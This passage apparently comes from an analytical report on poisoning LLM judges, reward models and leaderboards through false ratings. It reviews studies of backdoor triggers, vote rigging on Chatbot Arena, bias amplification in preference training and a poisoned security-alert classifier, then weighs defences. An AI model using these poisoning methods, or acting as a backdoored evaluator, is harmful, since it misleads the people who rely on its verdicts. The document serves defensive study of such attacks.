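The trigger also works outside the answer. When the researchers put the rare word in the instruction, the average score rose from 1.46 to 3.81, and when they put it in the rubric, from 1.48 to 4.44. The payments company's refund team can't edit reports, but it knows that every request to test its module will name the module, so that name could serve as the trigger. However, these tests assumed full access and used a rare word. "Refund" is common, so honest ratings of refund reports would compete with the false ones.

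### Judges that compare two answers

The annotator attack failed on judges that choose between two answers. Tong and colleagues trained Mistral on preference pairs and had it compare the attacker's model with a reference model, Gemma 9B. Before the attack, the attacker's model won between 19 and 28% of the comparisons. After annotator-level poisoning, its win rate fell with every trigger, to 25% with the rare word, 7.5% with the style trigger and 6.25% with the sentence-structure trigger.

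Full access helped only with the rare-word trigger, which won 95% of comparisons. The pairwise results for this trigger are in the paper's main text, but the failures of the other two triggers are in an appendix.

Annotator-level poisoning still cut the judge's clean agreement from about 77% to between 42% and 46%, which is worse than chance if ties aren't allowed. An attacker at this level would have ruined the evaluator without benefiting from it, and the company would probably notice.

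Tong and colleagues don't explain why the attack failed. The result also covers only backdoors, so it doesn't show that poisoning would fail if friends of vendor A simply voted for A's reports.

### The headline figures

According to the abstract of *BadJudge*, poisoning 1% of the training data triples the attacker's score. The experiment behind this figure used the rare word and gave the attacker full access. No test measured what a malicious annotator could do at 1%, so the figure can't be read as the effect of 100 fabricated ratings among the payments company's 10,000.

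The figure varies within the paper. In the main text, the score rises from 1.4 to 4.6, with a success rate of 81.2%. In the full results in the appendix, it rises from 2.03 to 4.54, with a success rate of 76.3%. The main text calls the loss of clean agreement marginal, at around 5 percentage points, but in the appendix agreement halves from 45% to 22.5%. The success rate also falls to 67.5% when the poisoning rate rises to 2%, which also suggests noise between runs. The appendix still supports the narrower claim that an attacker who controlled 1,000 well-chosen records out of 100,000 could strongly bias this judge.

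The abstract also claims 20% score inflation "under the weakest assumptions". This seems to refer to the rare-word trigger under web poisoning, where the average score rose by about one point on a five-point scale. Only one of the 80 answers got a 5, and the average fell slightly with the other two triggers.

Tong and colleagues also attacked a safety classifier, a small model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. Their paper gives different figures for the share of toxic prompts that the poisoned classifier let through: 89% in the abstract, 82.9% in the introduction, 83.9% in the text of the case study and 82.87% in its table. The table also shows that the classifier let through 45% of toxic prompts before poisoning, so by that measure the attack added about 38 percentage points.

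The result for a search model is clearer. After the researchers poisoned 10% of 200,000 passages, the model ranked a poisoned passage first for 96.9% of test queries, up from 0.7%.

Al Masoud and colleagues repeat the 1% and 20% figures in their review without these qualifications, so someone who reads the review first could easily overestimate what a few dishonest raters can do.

### Bias without an inserted trigger

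An attacker can also strengthen a bias that the judge already has. *BiasTrojan*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, uses authority bias and bandwagon bias. Authority bias favours texts that cite an expert or an official source, and bandwagon bias favours texts that appeal to majority opinion. A test report might include a statement that a senior engineer approved the results, or that most testers considered a defect minor. Such statements are often true and relevant, so a filter for strange text would be unlikely to remove them.

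*BiasTrojan* traces these biases to patterns that are common in pretraining data. The attack concentrates the patterns in preference pairs and adds false reasoning to support the biased choice. The researchers tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on human preference data and factual questions. They report that a few hundred samples were enough to produce a biased evaluator, that the bias spread to subjects the samples did not cover, and that it survived extensive further training.

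A few hundred poisoned samples is far fewer than the 10,000 in the main *BadJudge* experiment, but the poisoning rate also depends on the size of the training set. Three hundred samples would be 3% of the payments company's file, or all of the data in a fine-tuning run that used nothing else. Raters could supply the false reasoning only if the company trains its evaluator on their written explanations as well as their thumbs-up ratings.

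Unpoisoned judges also respond to such cues, which makes the damage from poisoning harder to measure. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) added biasing cues to 4,504 items. About 10% of correct verdicts became wrong for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 27% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 35% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some wrong verdicts also became correct (291 for Claude, compared with 384 that became wrong), so part of the effect may be instability rather than bias. *Justice or Prejudice* (2024) told judges what percentage of people held an opinion, and found that the influence differed between models without a clear pattern. If an auditor finds that an evaluator favours reports with an expert's endorsement, the bias may come from the original model rather than from the company's raters.

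Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that a backdoor survived further training on a series of other tasks, with over 99% persistence in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Those models were not judges, and the researchers designed the attack to last. An ordinary backdoor may be less durable. In *BadJudge*, further training on clean data removed most of the backdoor.

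### A model that dismissed alerts about one user

Security software raises alerts about suspicious activity, and someone has to decide which ones to investigate. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, trained models to make this decision and poisoned them to dismiss alerts about one particular user. This task is closer to the release gate than chatbot answers or the peer reviews that *AutoBackdoor* (2025) targets, because a user's name normally appears in alerts, just as a module's name does in test reports, and a wrong verdict means nobody looks further.

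Karlsen and Eilertsen made up 1,000 short alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious. They added 100 malicious alerts about the target user with the label "benign", giving a poisoning rate of about 9%. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, once on the clean alerts and once on the poisoned set. They tested the attack on another 100 malicious alerts about the target user.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary alerts, Llama | Accuracy on ordinary alerts, Qwen | Target user's malicious alerts dismissed, Llama | Target user's malicious alerts dismissed, Qwen |
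|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 17.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean alerts | 96% | 86% | 20% | 71% |
| Poisoned alerts | 82.7% | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |

The poisoned models may simply have called every alert benign, which could explain the outcome that Karlsen and Eilertsen describe as a perfect backdoor. Without fine-tuning, Qwen got 17.3% of the alerts right, which is what would happen if 17.3% of them were malicious and it called every alert malicious. In that case, a model that called every alert benign would get 82.7% right, the same score as both poisoned models. It would also dismiss all of the target user's alerts, along with everyone else's.

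The results fit a targeted backdoor and a classifier that stopped working equally well. Telling them apart requires knowing how often the poisoned models caught malicious alerts about other users, which the paper doesn't report. Qwen's results are also hard to interpret because it dismissed 71% of the target user's malicious alerts even after clean training.

Karlsen and Eilertsen imagine a security team that replaces its model with a fine-tuned version because the new one does better on a benchmark. If the new version were poisoned, the team would still see accuracy rise from about 18% to 82.7% and might be pleased. It would notice a loss only if it had also trained a clean version, which reached 96% with Llama. An evaluator of test reports could mislead a company in the same way if most reports deserve to pass, because a model that passes everything would then look accurate.

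The alerts were also far simpler than test reports. Each had a name, a line of text and a label, and all had the same structure, which Karlsen and Eilertsen acknowledge as a limitation. A test report contains much more information that could outweigh a name. The attacker in their scenario publishes the poisoned model, so the study shows what false labels might do once they are in the training data, but doesn't test whether a rater could put them there.

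### Whether the threat is practical

Tong and colleagues consider attacks on judges practical and describe a route for each level of access. Attackers can buy expired web domains that a public data set still links to and put poisoned text there. They can volunteer as annotators for open data projects. They can also upload a poisoned model and wait for someone to download it, which gives them full access.

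These arguments are weakest for the most dramatic results, the rise to 4.9 and the tripling at 1%. Both depend on full-access settings, which Tong and colleagues call "impractical" and include for completeness. A company could plausibly download a model from a stranger, as the alert scenario shows, but the threat would then come from its supplier rather than its raters.

The annotator route doesn't quite match the experiment either. Tong and colleagues' example is a public data set for which annotators wrote prompts and then rated two models' replies. Such annotators could put a trigger in the prompt but not in the reply, and the annotator experiment put it in the reply. The experiment with triggers in the instructions assumed full access. No experiment in the paper covers an attacker like the refund team, which chooses the reports but controls only their ratings, so such an attacker might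 do better or worse than the annotator results suggest.

Tong and colleagues also estimate that an attacker would need to poison only 2,400 of Chatbot Arena's questions and 900 of its votes, 1% of each, for the resulting judge to prefer the attacker's model 98.75% of the time. They did not run this attack. The success rate comes from their full-access experiment, and someone who only votes on the site can't select and alter other people's records.

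Whether anyone would poison a judge depends on how well other attacks work. Tong and colleagues argue that hiding instructions in the text being judged is a poorer attack, because the instructions look unnatural, providers soon block them, and they often raise scores only a little. But the studies that Al Masoud and colleagues reviewed suggest that such instructions can work well. One attack succeeded 89 to 99% of the time. In another study, success rates averaged 27 to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and 50 to 68% against open models. A vendor that writes the reports might try hidden instructions first, since they require no false ratings. The refund team doesn't write the reports, so it can't use this attack.

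Another way to attack a judge is to change its rubric. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an experiment by Ding and colleagues (2026), who reworded a judge's rubric without changing the judge's weights or training data. The judge's accuracy fell by up to 9.5% on helpfulness and 27.9% on harmlessness, but its performance on the validation benchmark did not fall. Independent evaluators rated the biased rubrics higher than the originals. Ding and colleagues edited the rubric directly, though, so their result doesn't show that false explanations could have the same effect through MemAlign's guidelines.

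The small size of the models tested is a less serious objection. *BadJudge* and the alert study used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. But a company that fine-tunes an evaluator on its own ratings may well choose a small open model, and *BiasTrojan* reports success with models of up to 70 billion parameters. Karlsen and Eilertsen also cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model stays nearly constant as the model and its training data grow. If this also holds for judges, using a larger model or more ratings would do little to protect the company.

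The researchers did all the poisoning themselves in *BadJudge* and the alert study, and neither paper documents an outsider corrupting a judge in real use. This is only a weak reason to doubt that such attacks are common, because a company could report one only after noticing that its evaluator was biased and tracing the bias to particular ratings.

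## What a biased evaluator does to the report writers it selects and trains

A company can use its evaluator to choose which report-writing agent to license, and can use the evaluator's scores to train one. If false ratings have biased the evaluator, the bias affects which agent the company licenses or how the trained agent writes. An agent keeps the habits it learned in training even if the company later replaces the evaluator.

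### Choosing between report writers

Suppose the payments company tries agents A and B on the same builds and licenses the one with the higher average grade. A fair evaluator would give A an average of 3.6 and B 3.9. A poisoned evaluator adds 0.5 points to any report with a certain feature, such as a closing statement that the build is stable. A includes this statement in 80% of its reports and B in 10%, so their averages become 4.00 and 3.95, and the company licenses A.

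Agent A overtakes agent B if b(f_A − f_B) is larger than B's true lead, where b is the bonus for the feature and f is the share of an agent's reports that contain it. If both agents use the feature equally often, the bonus doesn't change which one is selected, but it still helps bad builds pass the release gate.

Selection can also happen among one agent's drafts. The company might have its agent draft 32 reports on each build and file the one with the highest grade. If 1% of drafts contain the feature, independently of one another, then 27.5% of builds have at least one such draft (1 − 0.99^32). If the evaluator always grades drafts with the feature above those without it, 27.5% of filed reports would contain the feature, without any training.

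### Training on the evaluator's scores

In reinforcement learning, the agent writes reports, the evaluator scores them, and training makes high-scoring reports more likely. A penalty keeps the agent close to a reference model, usually the agent as it was before this training. The standard objective, given in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026), is the average score minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the agent's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probability of each report by e^(r/β), where r is the report's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

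If the evaluator prefers a report with the feature to an equally good one without it 65% of the time, their scores differ by ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62 under the Bradley–Terry model. With β = 1, a round of training multiplies the odds that a report has the feature by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86.

If the feature starts in 1% of reports, its odds are 1 to 99. Five rounds multiply those odds by 22, raising the share to 18%, and ten rounds multiply them by 488, raising it to 83%. The table shows how much the share depends on the strength of the bias.

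| How often the evaluator prefers the feature | Share after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 7.0% | 36% |
| 65% | 1.8% | 18% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 3.9% | 91% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An early check could easily miss the problem. If the evaluator prefers the report with the feature in 65% of comparisons, only 6% of reports have the feature after three rounds, and the evaluator still picks the report without it about a third of the time.

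### What the estimate assumes

The growth depends on the company resetting the reference model after each round, so that the penalty applies only to the latest change. This does happen in practice when companies train a model in several stages. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage process in which the second stage's model becomes the reference for the third. If the company instead kept the original agent as the reference, the share would stop at 1.8% however many rounds it ran. A weaker penalty makes the share grow faster. With β = 0.5, five rounds raise it as much as ten rounds do under the original penalty.

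The feature must also appear in some of the agent's reports already, because multiplying odds of zero gives zero. The vendor can make sure it does, but the refund team can only amplify habits the agent already has.

The estimate assumes that the feature is unrelated to quality. If reports with the feature tend to leave out reproduction steps, and this lowers their score by 0.3, the evaluator's net preference shrinks and the share after ten rounds is 20% instead of 83%. If it lowered their score by more than 0.62, the feature would die out.

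Finally, the evaluator's preference has to stay at 65% while the reports change. Afzali and colleagues found that a fixed judge can become unreliable when the text it judges changes. They trained a small judge on existing replies and used it to label new replies from a model in training. On a standard set of conversations, the trained model beat its starting version 55% of the time, compared with 85% when another reward model did the labelling. They attribute the poor result to the new replies being unlike those the small judge had learned from, although the two judges also differed in other ways. The evaluator's bias towards a feature could therefore weaken or grow during training.

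New ratings would also change the evaluator's preference for the feature. Suppose developers rate 1,000 reports per round, and honest raters approve 30% of those with the feature. If 1% of reports have it, five false good ratings are enough to bring their approval above 50%, but if 18% have it, 73 are needed. If the company retrains the evaluator on each round's ratings, the attackers have to keep submitting more false ratings to maintain the preference, provided that honest raters can see what is wrong with the reports.

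### Early experiments with preference training

Researchers studied this chain of effects on chatbots in 2023 and 2024, with models that are old and small by current standards. Their work is mainly useful for showing how much of a reward model's bias reaches the model it trains.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an annotator who writes prompts containing a secret word and then rates the more harmful of two replies as the better one. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. False ratings in 0.5% of the data cut the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the secret word from 75% to 44%. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed the same, even with false ratings in 10% of the data.

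Getting the backdoor into the chatbot took about 5%, ten times as much. During reinforcement learning, the attacker can no longer choose or label the replies and has to rely on the reward model. For the payments company, 5% would be 500 of its 10,000 ratings, instead of 50. Rando and Tramèr also found that smaller amounts were enough when they trained for longer or limited the attack to one harmful topic. The refund team's attack would be closer to the single-topic case.

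In *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the attacker reversed people's choices between answers without changing any text, as a dishonest rater of test reports would. The aim was to make a chatbot's answers longer, which costs customers more when they pay by length. The researchers reversed 5% of the choices in a large safety data set, picking those whose reversal would favour long answers without making the reward model much worse at judging safety.

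| Measure | Honest choices | 5% reversed at random among suitable pairs | 5% reversed after careful selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the longer answer higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63 | 74 | 86 |
| Reward model's accuracy on safety | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Harmful answers from the chatbot | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

Even after the attack, the reward model scored the longer answer higher only about half the time, yet the chatbot's answers became 36% longer. Safety accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so an auditor who looked only at that figure would have found nothing wrong. The same method raised the share of answers containing exclamation marks from 2% to 76%.

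The careful selection required access to the entire data set, which a rater at the payments company probably wouldn't have. Random reversal needs much less information, but the rise in harmful answers would make it easier to notice. A simple defence, removing the 5% of records with the highest training loss, reduced the average length only to 77 tokens.

*PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark that covered 21 models, found that larger models were not inherently more resistant to poisoned preference data.

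### The loop as measured

In *Best-of-Venom*, the closest experiment to the loop, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a chatbot mention one of six names, such as Coca-Cola, positively or negatively. The planted feature was in the replies, so the attack needed no trigger in the user's question. They added 3,500 false preference pairs to a set of 349,000 (1%) and 2,000 to a set of 44,000 (about 5%).

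In each of three rounds, the language model wrote 32 replies to each prompt, the poisoned reward model picked the best, and the researchers trained the language model to imitate those picks. By the end, 18 of the 24 attacks met the researchers' standard for success, which required the share of top-ranked replies with the planted mention to be rising and at least 10%. In five attacks, all of which tried to plant criticism, the share stayed at 3% or below. Criticism was generally harder to plant than praise.

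These results allow a rough check of the odds formula. For three attacks on the smaller data set, the table compares the formula's prediction with the share of prompts whose top-ranked reply had the planted mention. The prediction is based on how often the reward model scored a planted reply higher than the one people had originally preferred.

| Planted mention | Reward model's preference | Share before the first round | Formula after 3 rounds | Measured after 3 rounds |
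|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for Coca-Cola | 97% | 7.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Criticism of Coca-Cola | 71% | 0.8% | 11% | 11.2% |
| Criticism of Pfizer | 77% | 0.6% | 19% | 0.6% |

The close match for Coca-Cola is partly luck, because imitating the best of 32 replies is not the procedure the formula describes. The failure for Pfizer is more informative. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that in failed attacks, the model's own mentions differed from the attacker's examples, so the reward model favoured them less. An auditor estimating the loop for test reports should therefore measure the evaluator's preference on reports the agent itself wrote.

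The starting shares were high because the researchers also put the planted replies into the data for supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate good examples. When a clean reward model ranked the poisoned model's replies, it picked few with the planted mention until most of the replies had it. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore suggest getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the fine-tuning data.

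A company could easily break this rule without noticing. Suppose the payments company trains its own report writer to imitate reports that developers rated good, and trains its evaluator on the same ratings. Each false good rating then trains the writer to produce the feature and the evaluator to reward it.

### Small judges that label data for larger models

Human ratings can also affect far more training data than people see. The payments company could train a small evaluator on its 10,000 ratings, have it compare 100,000 pairs of reports, and train a larger report writer on those comparisons. The comparison data would contain only the evaluator's labels, so a search for fabricated human ratings there would find none.

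Afzali and colleagues tested what happens when the human data used to train a judge contains false preferences. They trained a judge with 0.5 billion parameters and used its labels to train a model with 7 billion. The judge was supposed to learn helpfulness, but the researchers added pairs that marked the harmful reply as better, choosing pairs where the difference between the replies was large. They then measured how often a separate reward model scored the larger model's replies to safety prompts above its replies from before this training.

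| Poisoning rate in the human data | All labels count equally | Labels weighted by the judge's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70.1% | 69.3% |
| 10% | 66.0% | 67.1% |
| 15% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| 20% | 62.2% | 65.1% |

Performance fell steadily but modestly as the poisoning rate rose. Going from 5% to 20% lowered it by 7.9 percentage points with equal weights and 4.2 with confidence weights. The paper reports no result without poisoning, so the loss at 5% is unknown. Differences of a point or so between the columns may be noise, since a single model's scores in the paper's other tests often varied by two or three points between parts of the test set.

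The weighting might not help against a strong backdoor. A label's weight is 2(p − 0.5), where p is the judge's probability for the reply it prefers. If bias makes the judge favour one of two otherwise equal reports with a probability of 65%, the label's weight is only 0.3. But if the judge has learned to prefer reports with a trigger with a probability of 97%, those labels get a weight of 0.94, more than most honest comparisons get. Afzali and colleagues tested a broad shift towards harmful replies, not a backdoor.

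### Poisoning more than one stage of training

Testing each training stage separately can underestimate an attack that spans several stages. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned supervised fine-tuning, the preference stage that follows it, or both, in Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The attack made a model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase.

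Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in fine-tuning gave the backdoor a success rate above 90%, but clean preference training then reduced it to nearly zero. The backdoor came back when the researchers also poisoned the preference data, which suggests that clean training had suppressed it without removing it.

The interaction depended on the training method. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on people's choices without a reward model, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs succeeded 92.8% of the time on the smallest Qwen model. Poisoning 1% of the pairs and 0.5% of the refusal examples succeeded every time, and that 0.5% was only about 22 of the 4,500 refusal examples.

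When a reward model was trained on the ratings and then used to train another model, the attack needed poisoned data in both the reward model's training set and the fine-tuning set. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect unless the fine-tuning data was also poisoned. This evidence is somewhat unclear, because the paper's caption says the comparison used the smallest Qwen model, which the text elsewhere calls entirely resistant. The result is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr, who report that the attack works without poisoned fine-tuning data, although their main experiments included it.

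Sanderson and colleagues used the same trigger at both stages in their strong combined attacks, although they describe the result as collaboration between attackers. When they gave each stage its own trigger, as two uncoordinated attackers would, the effects were separate and the later stage dominated. The vendor and the refund team might therefore not help each other by accident. One party with access to both the example reports and the ratings is a greater danger.

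If a company trains its own report writer with DPO, false ratings influence the writer more directly than they would through a separate reward model, and replacing the evaluator would not prevent this. That favours the reward model, although it is slower, as long as somebody has checked the example reports.

### Rewards that don't depend on ratings

Fabricated ratings can't influence a reward that doesn't use ratings. Sanderson and colleagues make this argument for GRPO, a training method in which a model writes several answers to each prompt, a fixed rule scores them, and the model learns from how each answer's score compares with the others. In mathematics, the rule might check the final answer against the known solution. They mention one exception, a decentralised system in which untrusted computers generate the answers and can submit poisoned ones.

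They did not test this, but the logic is sound within its limits. The protection comes from the rule, not from GRPO itself, so if the payments company used GRPO with its evaluator's grades as the reward, the false ratings would again influence training.

Such a rule can work for some claims in a test report. A program can rerun the listed steps to see whether the reported failure occurs, compare the stated operating system and build number with the logs, and check that every test marked as passed did run and pass. RUM, the contest grading system, already handles items with definite answers this way, though for grading, not training.

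Checking the claims in a report doesn't reveal what the report leaves out. An agent could earn full marks by accurately reporting three trivial defects and ignoring a serious one. The company can partly correct this by planting known defects in some builds and rewarding the agent for finding them, but an agent trained this way may get better at finding planted defects than real ones. Intermittent failures are also a problem, because an honest report of one may fail the check.

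Running the software doesn't test a report's other qualities, such as whether a description is clear, whether a defect is serious enough to delay a release, or whether the report gives a developer the right amount of detail. Judging these still requires people, or an evaluator that has learned from them. The development team facing a deadline also has a stake in these judgments, because it would gain a lot from an agent that describes serious defects as minor.

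Combining the two kinds of reward slows the loop but doesn't stop it. If automatic checks supply half of the score and the evaluator the other half, a feature that has no effect on the checks loses half its advantage. With a 65% preference, its share takes ten rounds instead of five to reach 18%, and twenty instead of ten to reach 83%.

A stricter design gives no reward to any report that fails a check, whatever score the evaluator gives it. This would stop the agent from learning to claim that it ran tests it had skipped, even if false ratings favoured such reports, but the agent could still learn to use a reassuring tone. The design also gives more power to whoever maintains the checks, so the company shouldn't let the refund team write the checks for its own module.

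## Deciding who may rate and what a false rating costs

A company that makes false ratings hard to submit will have fewer to find later. It can do this through its choices about who may rate, who picks the reports, what raters know about a report's author, and how much one person's ratings count. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from Chatbot Arena, where anyone can vote.

### False votes on Chatbot Arena

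Two studies from January 2025 added simulated false votes to copies of the site's records, so neither affected the real ranking. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, used 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 users, or about 3.5 votes per user. A user of the site enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. An attacker could still identify the models. The simulated attacker voted only when the target model appeared, and always voted for it, or always against it to lower its rank.

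| Target model | Change of rank | Genuine votes on the model | False votes needed | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2 to 1 | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 to 4 | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 to 1 | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| GPT-4o | 3 to 4 | 77,509 | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129 to 125 | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

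The 696 false votes for Gemini are 0.04% of all the votes on the site but 3.5% of the votes on that model. As with the refund module, the overall poisoning rate is a poor measure of the danger. Huang and colleagues write that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but their results include exceptions, such as the 3,125 needed to push GPT-4o down to fourth. They recomputed the ranking only once every 1,000 conversations, so the smaller figures are approximate.

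The attacker needed far more conversations than votes because the site chooses which models appear. For Gemini, it took about 65 conversations to cast one useful vote.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can raise a target model's ranking by voting in comparisons that don't include it. Every Bradley–Terry score depends on all the votes, so a false vote between two other models can move the target. They simulated 20,000 false votes in a ranking of 129 models, with an attacker who knew every model's name. Voting falsely only on the target raised it by 4 places on average, while voting falsely on every pair raised it by about 10. One target rose five or six places without appearing in any of the new comparisons. According to the abstract, hundreds of votes can improve a ranking, but the average gain of about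 10 places took 20,000.

When the payments company compares report-writing agents, it should keep people with ties to a vendor out of the whole tournament, not just out of comparisons that involve that vendor. A friend of vendor A who judges only B against C can still help A. If the three agents are about equally good and the company has compared each pair equally often, a false vote for C over B helps A overtake B half as much as a false vote for A over B would.

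### The price of an attack

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector,

where N is the number of actions (conversations or votes), m is the number that the site allows per account, and c_account and c_action are the costs of one account and one action. The last term is the one-off cost of learning to recognise the models, which they put at no more than $440. Without any defences, a single account is enough and actions are almost free, so $440 is roughly the whole price. The site did have some defences, including bot protection, so no real attacker faced a price that low.

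A limit of 100 conversations per account would force the Gemini attacker to obtain 450 accounts. Huang and colleagues also propose ignoring votes on prompts that have been used before. Each new prompt would cost the attacker about $2.20, for a total of $99,000 if every conversation needs one, but only about $1,500 if the rule covers just the 696 conversations that end in a vote.

Requiring users to log in with an email address or phone number makes accounts more expensive for attackers, and most honest users already have one. However, people may behave differently when they are no longer anonymous. Huang and colleagues suggest basing a rate limit on honest users' behaviour, for instance by setting it at the median. A limit at the median can restrict almost half of honest users, specifically those who contribute the most.

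Both studies also tried to recognise false votes by their pattern. Huang and colleagues caught attackers who voted at random on the models they didn't care about, but not attackers who copied the public ranking. They could catch the copiers too if the site published a slightly wrong ranking, but honest readers would also see it. Min and colleagues suspended accounts that made the same choice many times in a row. This removed 80% of the target model's gain when the attacker always abstained on other models, but an attacker can easily vary those votes.

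Min and colleagues also discarded votes against any model with at least a 70% chance of winning, based on existing scores. The most effective attacks still gained six or seven places. The filter also removes honest votes. If the favourite wins 70% of the honest votes in a pair, the site discards the other 30%.

Huang and colleagues concede that they can't stop a rich attacker, who could hire many real people to vote. The site's developers, who worked on the study, said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

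### What the site has changed since

When Huang and colleagues wrote, the site was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots. The site is now called Arena, and its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), covers which models it lists and how it pairs them but doesn't mention logins or bot checks. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to enter the ranking. If those votes date from before the model's public release, its score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

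Arena also publishes its ranking code and part of its data so that outsiders can audit the results, but this openness can help attackers too. In the more realistic of Min and colleagues' simulations, with 25 models, an attacker who had the full voting records gained about five places on average, compared with about three for one who saw only the public scores. The payments company could avoid this trade-off by giving the individual ratings to an auditor and only the totals to everyone else.

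In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that users' votes on these comparisons have counted since May. The extra votes each day should dilute false ones, but they also brought two new biases. Users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena now estimates both effects and subtracts them. A company that asks developers to rate whichever test report they have open may also find biases in the ratings.

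Since July 2026, Arena has also used reward models built on millions of users' preferences to rank models, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). A false vote could therefore bias an automatic evaluator as well as a ranking. Neither of the 2025 studies tested this.

### A single user's votes

*LLM Hypnosis*, a study from MIT, tested whether one user's votes can change a chatbot that learns from feedback. The simulated user could write prompts and upvote or downvote answers, but the model wrote all the answers. The prompts made the model give a false answer some of the time, and the user upvoted that answer when it appeared.

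In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, using KTO, a method that learns from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They then asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement. The model chose the false statement about an invented animal 51% of the time, up from 5% before the attack, and 65% of the time when the attacker's prompts also contained the question the attacker wanted to influence. For invented financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by only a few points, so the test would not have revealed the attack.

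The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. With up to 5,000 examples, 40% of them false, the model still gave its old answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 false examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code, where the 200 false examples were enough to make the model leave out a security check in 60% of its programs. The researchers suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than overturning what it knows. For the payments company, that would make a report writer's habit of playing down defects an easier target than a new false belief.

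The training method also mattered. With DPO, the model chose the false statement 11% of the time, far less than the 51% with KTO, and gave false open answers 5% of the time. The paper nevertheless calls the effects of the two methods comparable.

The attack worked surprisingly well even when ordinary feedback far outnumbered the false examples. In the financial news test, 100 false examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false statement 73% of the time. The ordinary feedback was about other subjects, so it hardly contradicted the attacker. As with the frequency matcher, the result applies best to features that honest raters have rarely seen.

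The researchers put the false votes into the training data themselves and did not simulate a limit on votes per user. In practice, such a limit could stop one account from submitting 100 or 200 votes on one subject.

### Identity, assignment and conflicts of interest

The payments company can easily verify identity because its developers already have staff logins. It should remove rating rights from shared accounts, test accounts and the vendor's support accounts. N/m in the cost formula then becomes the number of people an attacker has to recruit. The refund team needs 41 false ratings to change the evaluator's verdict on its reports, so a limit of five refund ratings per person would force it to find nine people. But if the limit resets every month, one developer can do it in nine months.

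Verifying raters' identities reduces their privacy. A developer who thinks a manager can see every rating may be afraid to rate a convenient report badly, or may inflate ratings under pressure. The company can store names separately from the ratings and open the list of names only for an investigation. It shouldn't delete the names, because then it couldn't remove one person's ratings later.

The refund team's attack also depends on choosing which reports to rate. Suppose the company assigns reports at random and five members of the team each rate 200. Since about 1% of reports concern refunds, the five see only about ten refund reports. If they falsely rate all ten as good, approval of refund reports rises from 30% to 36%. It rose to 65% when the team chose 100 reports itself. The company also has to limit skipping, or raters can pass over reports until they get one they want, as the simulated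 attacker on Chatbot Arena did.

Random assignment takes time, because developers have to read reports they don't need for their work. The experts in the crowdsourced-testing study needed nine minutes per report, and at that rate 10,000 ratings take 1,500 hours. Someone from another team may also fail to notice that a refund report leaves out an important case. A less demanding arrangement is to let everyone rate what they like, but train the evaluator only on the ratings of assigned reports. Feedback on other reports can still go to the vendor as comments.

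Hiding which agent wrote a report is useful when the company compares vendors, because it discourages people from voting for a familiar name out of loyalty. It requires little beyond removing names and logos. But it doesn't deter the refund team, which cares about the module and not the author. The company can't hide the module, since nobody can judge a report without knowing what it covers.

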